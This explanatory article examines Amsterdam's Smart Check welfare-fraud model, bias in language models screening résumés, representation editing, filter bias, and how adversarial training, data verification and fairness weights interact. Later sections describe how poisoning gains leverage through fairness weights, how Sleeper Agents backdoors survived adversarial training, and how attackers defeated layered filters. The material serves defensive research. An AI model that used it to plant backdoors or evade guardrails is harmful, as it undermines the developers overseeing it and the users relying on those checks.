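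When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to an investigator, who can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted its Smart Check system to take over the first screening, so that fewer people would be investigated and a larger share of investigations would find a real problem. It also expected to save €2.4 million a year.

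The model gave each application a score for how "investigation-worthy" it was, using 15 inputs such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, as well as stand-ins such as postcodes. It chose a type of model that lets staff see how each input affects the score. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an employee, who checked whether it needed investigating. A second employee investigated it and a third made the final decision, according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system.

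Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations, so its labels came from the judgement of city staff, which the city admitted was partly subjective. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that the mix of cases was also unusual, because more than half of the training examples were investigation-worthy, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

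### The first bias and the city's measure of fairness

In May 2022 the city ran the model on about 11 months of recent applications. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers showed the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

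The table gives Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows look worse for non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth looks worse for Dutch ones. The city chose the second row, the *false positive share*, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the fourth because it thought that measure was more about efficiency than about the effect on vulnerable people.

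Equalising the false positive share would have met the city's definition of fairness but left the people the city most wanted to protect worse off than others in the same position. Wrongly flagged applicants made up 13.7% of all Dutch applicants and 25.9% of the Dutch applicants who needed no investigation, so about 53% of Dutch applicants needed none. The same calculation gives about 40% for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7% as well, a non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant who needed none.

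### What reweighing changed

The team reweighted the training data only by whether applicants had a Western or non-Western nationality. Among cases that warranted investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. For the remaining cases, it did the reverse.

This worked on the test data. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of false positives, and in the city's internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, took the result as permission to continue.

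The model still wrongly flagged men more often than women, and the gap in the share of flags that were wrong (the table's last row) grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports considers this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed. That slightly overstates the case, because better predictions can narrow several gaps at once.

The original model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and reweighing widened the difference. Smart Check had no input for nationality, so the new weights could only change how it treated inputs such as assets and addresses. Those changes applied to everyone, including people whose circumstances had nothing to do with migration, which may explain the effect on parents. The city didn't notice this effect because it hadn't checked whether applicants had children.

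### The pilot

Between April and August 2023, the city used the model on new applications, this time with real consequences. Smart Check scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 (26%), according to Çapkurt's (2025) article on legal protection against risk profiling, *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*. Applicants could opt out, but nobody did.

The bias had changed direction, and Smart Check now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model's main effect was to increase the number of investigations, and that it was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

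The city's evaluation was more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two sides may have counted different things. An employee went through a six-question checklist for each flagged application before anyone investigated it, so the number of flags differed from the number of investigations. There may also have been no good basis for comparison, since Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center's article, however, describes a person reviewing the same applications in parallel.

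The excess of flags probably has a simple cause. If half of the training examples are investigation-worthy, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.27 to 1. Suppose only 7% of new applications are investigation-worthy, which is the share that caseworkers flagged. The odds then have to be multiplied by 7/93:

$$1.27 \times \frac{7}{93} \approx 0.096$$

This corresponds to a probability of about 9%. The city would then have been flagging people whose real risk was 9% as if their risk were 56%. Lighthouse Reports also suspects the cut-off was too low and says raising it would have been easy. But a higher cut-off wouldn't explain why the bias had reversed.

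Chance might explain part of the reversal. Suppose half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied. A 22% gap would then mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. If the model treated both sexes alike, a difference at least that large would still occur roughly one time in six. The real number of wrong flags could change this result, but the pilot was clearly small for a test of whether the model treated men and women alike.

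The journalists' analysis also has limits. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent the city their tests and received totals. The city couldn't fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

### Why the city stopped

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. De Koning and others on the team had wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. In April 2024 the city council agreed with the decision.

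The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The true cost is uncertain because existing staff in several departments did much of the work.

Çapkurt objects to the reason the city gave, arguing that nobody can rule out bias with certainty and that the city should have asked how much bias is acceptable and how to minimise the harmful kinds. Çapkurt is vice-chair of Amsterdam's Personal Data Commission, which had approved the project, but the argument is sound, because the city's standard would have required the caseworkers to stop as well.

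Instead, the caseworkers took over again. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, points out that the city went back to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

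### Objections to the system itself

Some critics would have rejected Smart Check even if it had passed every test. In March 2022, the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their representatives, advised the city to stop. It considered using so much personal data disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed some inputs, including age, but continued. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the council, told the journalists that it had always said the caseworkers were biased too.

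Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned before the pilot that reweighing by nationality could leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to those in certain neighbourhoods. He also questioned whether a government may judge citizens by what other people did in the past. He suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply for it.

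Amnesty International (2023) called for bans on government use of self-learning and "black box" algorithms, and on using a person's origin in risk profiles. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that advises on such systems, would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions.

A larger test could check De Zwart's warning about subgroups, but no fairness method could answer his objection to judging people by past data, which is not an empirical claim. The objection also applies to some extent to caseworkers, who rely on experience with earlier applicants. But a caseworker can listen to an applicant's explanation during the first screening, while a model with 15 fixed inputs has no way to take it into account.

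### Group membership in ordinary text

Smart Check made one yes-or-no decision per application, so the city could count its errors and adjust its training data. A general-purpose language model has no single decision to adjust. The same model may screen job applicants and answer medical questions, and each company that uses it writes its own instructions. The developer also has no table of past hiring decisions to reweigh, because the model learned mainly from ordinary text.

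Leaving out the protected attribute is also harder. A first name often reveals a person's sex and may suggest ethnic origin. If a company removes names, the model may still infer these attributes from dialect, university or job history.

Researchers usually test for this with paired résumés, a method economists had already used on human employers. They take a real résumé, make copies that differ only in the name, and compare how often each version gets an interview. Any systematic difference must come from the name, so they don't need to know who would have done the job well.

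### Hiring tests with realistic details

Two earlier studies of this kind, by Tamkin and colleagues (2023) and Veldanda and colleagues (2023), found that a simple instruction not to discriminate was enough to remove most racial and gender bias. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether such an instruction still worked when the task was more like real recruitment.

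The researchers used 111 real résumés from the information technology sector and changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman. The models had to answer yes or no to whether the candidate should get an interview, in some tests after a short explanation. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a brief legal reminder to a detailed set of fairness principles. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open-weight models.

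With a simple prompt, the models showed almost no bias. The researchers then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its public careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these additions, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points, despite the instructions against bias. Any clear bias favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

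The models' explanations sounded neutral even though their decisions differed by race or sex, so a recruiter reading the explanations one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

In another test the researchers removed the names from the résumés and added one line about membership of a university's alumni network. Some résumés named Howard University or Morehouse College, which have mostly Black students, and others named Georgetown or Emory, which don't. The added line was enough to produce bias. A university also signals prestige and other things, so this test isolates race less well than the one with names.

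Other studies that Karvonen and Marks cite also found bias in hiring, though not always as much. An and colleagues (2025) included job descriptions and locations in a large study and found differences of only 1–2%. Wang and colleagues (2024) found a bias against men using JobFair, a hiring benchmark. Context therefore seems to matter a lot, so it is risky to generalise from any one prompt. Karvonen and Marks tested models from mid-2025 or earlier, and the size of the effect may be quite different in models available in late 2026.

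### Changing the model's representations

Instructing a model not to use information about race and sex leaves that information in the model. Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove it, using a technique called *affine concept editing*.

They first ran invented scenarios through a model, some about women and some about men, and averaged its representations for each group in every layer. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction $u$ of length 1 that roughly corresponds to gender. They also computed $b$, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. Whenever the model later reads a résumé, the program changes each representation $v$ to

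$$v' = v + (b - v \cdot u)\,u$$

Suppose a résumé's representation has only two numbers, $v = (5, 5)$, and that the gender direction is $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the midpoint is 6. The résumé's position along the gender direction is $5 \times 0.6 + 5 \times 0.8 = 7$, which is 1 past the midpoint. Moving it back by 1 along that direction gives $(4.4, 4.2)$. The same adjustment puts every résumé at 6 along the gender direction, whatever the name on it, and doesn't change anything the model has encoded at right angles to that direction. The researchers did the same for race.

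This reduced the bias to below 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually to below 1, including the test with universities. The directions came from invented scenarios but worked on real résumés, which suggests they aren't tied to one kind of prompt. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan (2025) to erase race from two smaller models had only halved the bias and worked poorly with other prompts.

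Scores on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell modestly, by less than 0.5% for two of the open-weight models and by 1–3.7% for the Gemma 3 models. Setting the position to zero instead of the midpoint did more damage, and some models stopped giving valid answers.

The method requires access to the model's internal numbers, so a company that uses a commercial model over the internet can't apply it, though the developer could. Someone also has to choose the attributes in advance, as Amsterdam did with nationality. Removing race and gender, for example, doesn't address disability bias, which other researchers have also found in hiring.

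### How developers train and test for bias

Before release, a developer can also fine-tune a model against bias by giving it pairs of prompts that differ only in a name and rewarding it for answering both alike. This resembles adversarial training and probably has the same weakness, since a model that learns to treat short, simple pairs equally may still fail when the prompt contains three pages about a company's culture.

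Developers' system cards have often reported test results on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories. A typical story might mention a young man and an old man in a phone shop, and the question is which of them couldn't use the new phone. The story doesn't include the answer, so the right choice is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the old man is relying on a stereotype. A second version adds that the young man had to ask for help, which makes him the right answer.

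The second version is meant to detect a model that has learned to avoid the subject. A model that always answers that nobody can tell looks perfectly unbiased on the first version but gets every question in the second wrong. Good scores on both are still weak evidence of how a model would behave in hiring, because the stories are short and have one correct answer. They are closer to Karvonen and Marks's simple prompts, on which the models also did well.

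### When a difference between groups is real

Treating groups alike is a mistake when they differ in a relevant way. Women get breast cancer far more often than men, so a medical model that gave both the same risk would either miss many women's cancers or alarm many men needlessly.

Reweighing can cause a milder form of this error. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated patients from two groups, using labels that were correct by design. In one set-up, the smaller group made up a fifth of the patients, and 13.5% of its members had a condition, compared with 10% of the larger group. Reweighing hardly changed overall accuracy. It narrowed the gap between the two groups' rates of missed cases, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the smaller group. That group's rate of missed cases rose by 6 percentage points,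 or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members.

Whether this counts as harm depends on how accurate the labels are. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression, which doctors may diagnose less often in women from ethnic minorities because they screen fewer of them. If the records understate a group's risk, reweighing may partly correct the error. If the records are accurate, reweighing makes the model worse for whichever group has the higher risk.

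Amsterdam couldn't easily tell which of these applied. In its data, non-Dutch applicants were more often marked as worth investigating, but the city's own staff had made those judgements. If the staff were right, reweighing may have caused the model to miss more errors in migrants' applications, and some of those people could later have had to repay benefits, which is the harm the city had set out to prevent.

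The same edit to a language model can be right for one use and wrong for another. A recruiter wants the model to ignore an applicant's sex, but a doctor who describes a patient's chest pain needs it to take the patient's sex into account. Karvonen and Marks's results on MMLU suggest that their edit leaves most general knowledge intact, but MMLU isn't designed to detect whether a model has lost the ability to consider sex where it is relevant. A company can avoid this problem by applying the edit only when screening résumés, rather than building it into a general-purpose model.

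### From test data to real use

Amsterdam's first test worked as a preventive control should, revealing a large bias against migrants before the model had affected any applicants. Passing the second test meant much less, because it covered only one kind of error and the groups the city had thought to compare. The applications were also more than a year old when the pilot began.

Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that you can only really determine discrimination once it has occurred. The first test shows that this isn't always true, but it was true during the pilot, when the city could only find out whether the model discriminated by letting it make mistakes about real people.

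If equal numbers of men and women apply, a city needs about 800 wrongly flagged people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 22% gap between the two groups, about four times as many as in the example above. The additional 12 months that de Koning wanted might have supplied enough cases, but only by wrongly flagging several hundred more people. Comparing smaller groups, such as migrant women with children, would require far more cases.

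A city that investigates only the applications a model flags learns little about the ones the model wrongly lets through. If the model sends investigators mainly to one group, most of the errors they find will be in that group, and the next model will learn from those records. Algorithm Audit's *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, its advice on welfare profiling in Rotterdam, therefore recommends adding some cases chosen by experts and others chosen at random. Random checks give an unbiased estimate of each group's error rate, but they mean investigating people whom nobody suspects.

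Employers who use language models have an easier test. Before the model screens anyone, they can take pairs of résumés that differ only in the name and run them through their own prompt with their own job advertisements. They can repeat this whenever they change the prompt or the model. Both résumés in a pair should get the same answer, so employers don't have to wait for outcomes or put real applicants at risk. However, the test won't show whether the model unfairly penalises women for career breaks, because both résumés contain the same break.

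## How the three measures affect one another

A developer who uses all three measures can't add up their separate benefits, because each measure changes the data or the model that the others work on. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, survey such side effects and suggest that many of them come from overfitting and memorisation. A model tends to memorise rare examples instead of learning a general pattern, and a defence that changes how much the model memorises also changes the model's exposure to other risks.

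The survey mostly finds conflicts among the three measures. Adversarial training and removing unusual training examples both tend to increase unequal treatment, and fairness constraints make poisoning easier. One helpful side effect is that methods that look for unusual examples can also catch adversarial ones. The survey gives the direction of each effect but not its size.

### Whose text the filters remove

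Poison detectors that flag unusual examples have difficulty distinguishing poisoned records from rare but genuine ones. Spectral signatures, for example, could remove a genuine record belonging to a small group because its representation lies far from the rest. Li and colleagues acknowledge that rare, harmless examples can get extreme values on the measures their poison filter uses. Duddu and colleagues cite research in which outlier removal flagged minority records too often, and flagged more of them as the dataset grew.

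Filters for offensive text can have a similar effect. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that check a finished language model's inputs or outputs. The tests used sentences from Common Crawl that mention people's gender or region of origin. The table shows the share of mentions that each of six systems flagged. The seventh, a filter called HateBERT, flagged almost nothing.

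| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock blocklist (filter) | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase slur list (filter) | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma classifier (filter) | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| Llama-Guard (guardrail) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

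Nearly all of the difference in how often the filters flag transgender and cisgender mentions comes from the Shutterstock blocklist, which flags any text containing a word from a list of sexual vocabulary, regardless of context. The slur list flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, so the difference depends heavily on which filter a developer chooses.

These percentages don't show how much text about each group a developer would lose, because the sample isn't ordinary web text. The paper describes it as sentences that at least one filter had flagged. That can't be true of every sentence, since the four filters' rates for cisgender mentions add up to only 77%. In a sample selected this way, a group's rate for one filter also depends on how often the other filters flagged that group. Running each filter on unselected text would give a better estimate.

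Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged, including a sentence that praised a drag queen character. The researchers had picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the share of mistakes in normal use may well be lower. The students agreed with each other only moderately.

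*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), which Stranisci and colleagues cite, found that removing "toxic" language can make a model worse at handling the language of minority groups, including their dialects. A fairness method can give more weight to the remaining text about a group, but it can't restore what a filter has deleted. It is therefore better to compare a filter's false positive rates across groups before deleting anything.

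### Classes and groups that gain little robustness

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with and without PGD adversarial training. Without it, the network misclassified 1.8% of ordinary car images, 11.3% of ordinary cat images, and all attacked images of both. Adversarial training raised the error rate on ordinary images to 6.1% for cars and about 34% for cats, and lowered the error rate on attacked images to 34.3% for cars and 82.7% for cats. Cats therefore lost more accuracy and gained less protection than cars, although the dataset has the same number of images of each.

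In a simplified version of the paper's explanation, each image is a single number. Cars are normally distributed around −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and cats, which vary more, around 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The cut-off with the fewest errors is −0.34, which misclassifies 5% of cars and 12% of cats. If an attacker can move any image by 1, the cut-off with the fewest errors under attack is 0.24. On ordinary images, this second cut-off misclassifies 1% of cars and 19% of cats. The average error rate rises only from 8.5% to 10%, so it reflects little of the change in each class.

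Xu and colleagues' remedy increases the loss weight of classes with high error rates and trains the model on stronger attacks against those classes. They compared it with a version of Agarwal and colleagues' reductions method that changes only the weights. The table shows error rates on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Ordinary images, average | Ordinary images, worst class | Attacked images, average | Attacked images, worst class |
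|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 15.5% | 33.8% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| PGD with reductions | 19.2% | 28.3% | 58.2% | 80.1% |
| Xu and colleagues' remedy | 17.0% | 26.8% | 52.7% | 69.5% |

The remedy lowered average accuracy on ordinary images by 1.5 percentage points, but caused no loss on a dataset of house numbers. Changing the weights alone did little to improve the worst class's results under attack. When the researchers gave extra weight to resisting attacks on one class, the network made more mistakes on that class's ordinary images.

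Later methods also mostly adjust weights or attack strength for each class, according to *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025). *GF-Score* (2026) proposes a way to measure the differences between classes without retraining the model or attacking it, so a developer could check for them before release.

Cats and cars aren't protected groups, so these results don't show what happens to groups of people. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) tested adversarial training on the Adult income data, with and without a limit on the difference between men's and women's average predicted probability of a high income. The table gives the results for a small neural network under attack. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on high earners and accuracy on everyone else. The gaps are men's rate minus women's, in percentage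 points.

| Training | Balanced accuracy | Gap in predicted high earners | Gap in high earners correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.8% | 24.2 | 6.4 |
| Adversarial | 74.2% | 18.9 | 9.9 |
| Adversarial with fairness limit | 71.1% | 9.6 | −9.8 |

Adversarial training largely stopped the attack from widening the gap in predictions, but hardly changed the gap of about 18 points that already existed on unaltered data. The fairness limit then halved the gap but lowered balanced accuracy by 3.1 points, or by 4.6 points for a simpler model. It also reversed the other gap, so that the model recognised high-earning women more often than high-earning men. The size of this reversal is uncertain because the researchers repeated the experiment only three times and the results varied by about 5 points.

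Duddu and colleagues cite work showing that fairness constraints can make adversarial attacks easier by moving some people closer to the cut-off between the two predictions. That didn't happen here, where the attack changed 3.0% of the network's correct predictions with the fairness constraint and 3.3% without it. But the attack altered inputs such as age and hours worked, and a real applicant would find it hard to change their age.

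### Why fairness weights can strengthen poison

Many fairness methods give the records of a small group more weight. With $g$ groups, a common choice in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (2024) is

$$c = \frac{1}{g\,\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the group's share of the data. If a bank has 9,000 records from group A and 1,000 from group B, the weights are about 0.56 and 5. Now suppose that 100 of group B's records are false. They make up 1% of the data but have 5% of the total weight. In group A, 100 false records would have only 0.56%, so an attacker gets nine times as much influence by targeting the smaller group.

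Constraints on error rates have a similar effect, because to satisfy them the model has to fit the small group's records, including the false ones. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tested this on the COMPAS data. In one attack, the attacker could only choose which genuine records to add, without changing their labels. The table shows the results when the added records amounted to 10% of the clean data. The gap is the larger of the two differences in error rates between black and white defendants, measured on new data.

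| Model | Gap without attack | Gap with attack |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 21 points | 26 points |
| Reductions, limit of 10 points | 11 points | 29 points |
| Reductions, limit of 1 point | 6 points | 37 points |
| Equalised odds after training | 7 points | 53 points |

The models with the strictest fairness constraints were the fairest without an attack but the least fair under attack. The attacker mostly added records to the smallest combination of race and outcome. The unconstrained model got nearly all of these records wrong, while the constrained models fit some of them but became less accurate on other records. When the added records amounted to 20% of the clean data, the constrained models were hardly more accurate than always predicting the most common outcome.

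The experiment probably exaggerates the danger. Chang and colleagues removed hard-to-predict records from the clean data, then made them available to the attacker, who also knew the training data and the fairness constraint. Still, all the models faced attackers with the same powers, and those with a fairness constraint did worse.

Later research also finds that poisoning can make models less fair. *Fairis* (2026) describes an attack on models that several organisations train together. The attack increased the disparity between groups by up to 90%, and an existing fairness-aware method for combining the organisations' contributions failed to contain it. In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) made models without fairness constraints extremely unfair, but their main results come from adding as many poisoned records as there were real ones. Accuracy usually fell by more than 20 points,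 which a developer would notice.

Honest labelling mistakes can do similar damage. When developers don't know who belongs to which group, some methods look for neglected examples by giving more weight to those with a high loss. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out that mislabelled examples also have a high loss, so these methods give them more weight too. They found that mistakes concentrated in minority groups did a lot of harm, even to a method designed for wrong labels. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) gives a theoretical argument that weighting by known group may cope better if mistakes are spread evenly.

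One remedy is to set the weights by comparing the training data with a small set of carefully checked examples. In *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), accuracy for the worst-off group fell only slightly when up to 40% of the labels in the data being weighted were wrong, because nearly all the mislabelled minority examples got weights close to zero. A bank could check a few hundred records from each group against the original files and use them to set the weights, which would take far less work than checking every record.

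Another approach corrects a model's average errors across many overlapping groups. In *Multigroup Robustness* (2024), researchers corrupted the labels of one group in US income data, and a method of this kind kept accuracy for other groups about the same.

### Adversarial training on poisoned data

Adversarial training could make a model more or less vulnerable to poisoning. It teaches the model to rely on features that small changes can't alter, which should weaken poisoning that depends on fragile features. But it also needs larger models, and larger models memorise poisoned examples more easily. Duddu and colleagues cite an attack that reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained models by poisoning the stable features instead.

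That attack lowers overall accuracy rather than planting a backdoor. The effect of adversarial training on backdoors probably depends on the trigger. If the trigger is a faint pattern within the allowed change of 8 out of 255 per pixel, the attacks used in training can erase it, so the model may learn not to depend on it. A brightly coloured pixel is well outside that limit, so training doesn't teach the model to ignore it. The *Sleeper Agents* experiments showed that backdoors in language models survived adversarial training. Resistance to altered inputs is therefore not evidence that a model has no backdoor.

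Strict filtering of training data also leaves fewer of the examples that adversarial training needs. Developers who fill the gap with generated images need to know whether anyone could have tampered with the image generator.

### Whether two measures miss the same cases

Suppose one measure misses 200 of 1,000 harmful cases (20%) and another misses 300 (30%). If the failures are independent, the second measure misses 30% of the 200 that got past the first, which leaves 60 cases, or 6%. If the second measure misses every case that the first misses, all 200 get through, or 20%. In the best case, the second measure catches all 200.

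This calculation applies only to measures against the same failure. Reweighing a bank's records won't stop a prompt injection that adversarial training missed.

In their audit of filters and guardrails, Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement between systems with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was about 0.5 between the Shutterstock blocklist and two of the guardrails, 0.25 between the blocklist and the third, and 0.6 between the first two guardrails. These systems clearly don't flag text independently, but this is only indirect evidence on whether they fail independently. They may agree because they catch the same harmful text or because they wrongly flag the same harmless text, and neither explanation shows how often they miss the same harmful text.

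The guardrails also flagged between 1.5% and 4.2% of the 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, often for reasons the filters don't cover, such as privacy. Measures that check for different problems are probably less likely to fail together.

The measures are unlikely to fail independently against a determined attacker, because the attacker looks for cases that defeat all of them. In Gray Swan's coding tests, an extra filter stopped most attempts against Claude Fable 5.1, but at least one attack still succeeded in nearly every scenario. O'Brien and colleagues combined data filtering with circuit breaking, but this also failed when they retrained the model and then supplied the missing text.

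A developer can measure the overlap by testing both measures on the same known harmful cases and counting how many get past both. Without this test, 20% is the safer figure to plan with in this example.

False alarms also add up. If two filters wrongly remove 5% and 4% of harmless text and their mistakes are independent, they remove 8.8% together. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the total is smaller, but the loss falls more heavily on the same people. For example, a filter may remove text about transgender people from the training data, and a guardrail may then block a user's question about the subject.

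### Comparing the measures and choosing an order

| | Training data verification | Adversarial training | Fairness-aware algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure addressed | Poisoned, mislabelled or dangerous training data | Inputs crafted to cause errors | Unequal errors or outcomes between groups |
| Main cost | Lost data, storage and staff time | Computation and accuracy on ordinary inputs | Some accuracy, and errors that move from one person to another |
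| Who bears it | The developer, people whose text the filters remove, and users who need the missing knowledge | The developer and ordinary users, especially those with hard cases | People whose decisions change, sometimes in the group the method should help |
| Evidence before release | Signed records, tests with planted poison, and false positive rates for each group | Success rates of adaptive attacks for each class or scenario | Error rates for each group before and after, on carefully checked data |
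| Best-documented gap | Poison that looks like ordinary data | Attacks unlike those used in training | Wrong labels, and groups that nobody compared |

None of the studies above compares different orders, but their results suggest a sensible one:

1. Decide which attacks and groups matter, and have people check a small test set for each group.
2. Verify the training data before anything else, because the other two measures learn from it and fairness weights can multiply its errors. Then compare how much of each group's data the filters removed, and plant some harmless poison to see whether the checks find it.
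3. Carry out adversarial training, together with any fairness weights or limits that apply during training. Afterwards, measure accuracy for each group on ordinary and attacked inputs, and test for backdoors again.
4. Adjust any cut-offs last, because adversarial training changes the scores they depend on. Then repeat the attacks and compare several kinds of error between groups, since fixing one gap can reverse another.

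With a language model, these steps may be months apart. The developer filters text before pretraining, does most adversarial training during fine-tuning, and tests for bias in the finished product. Each later stage adds data, such as generated attacks and model-written answers, and this data needs the same checks as the original text.
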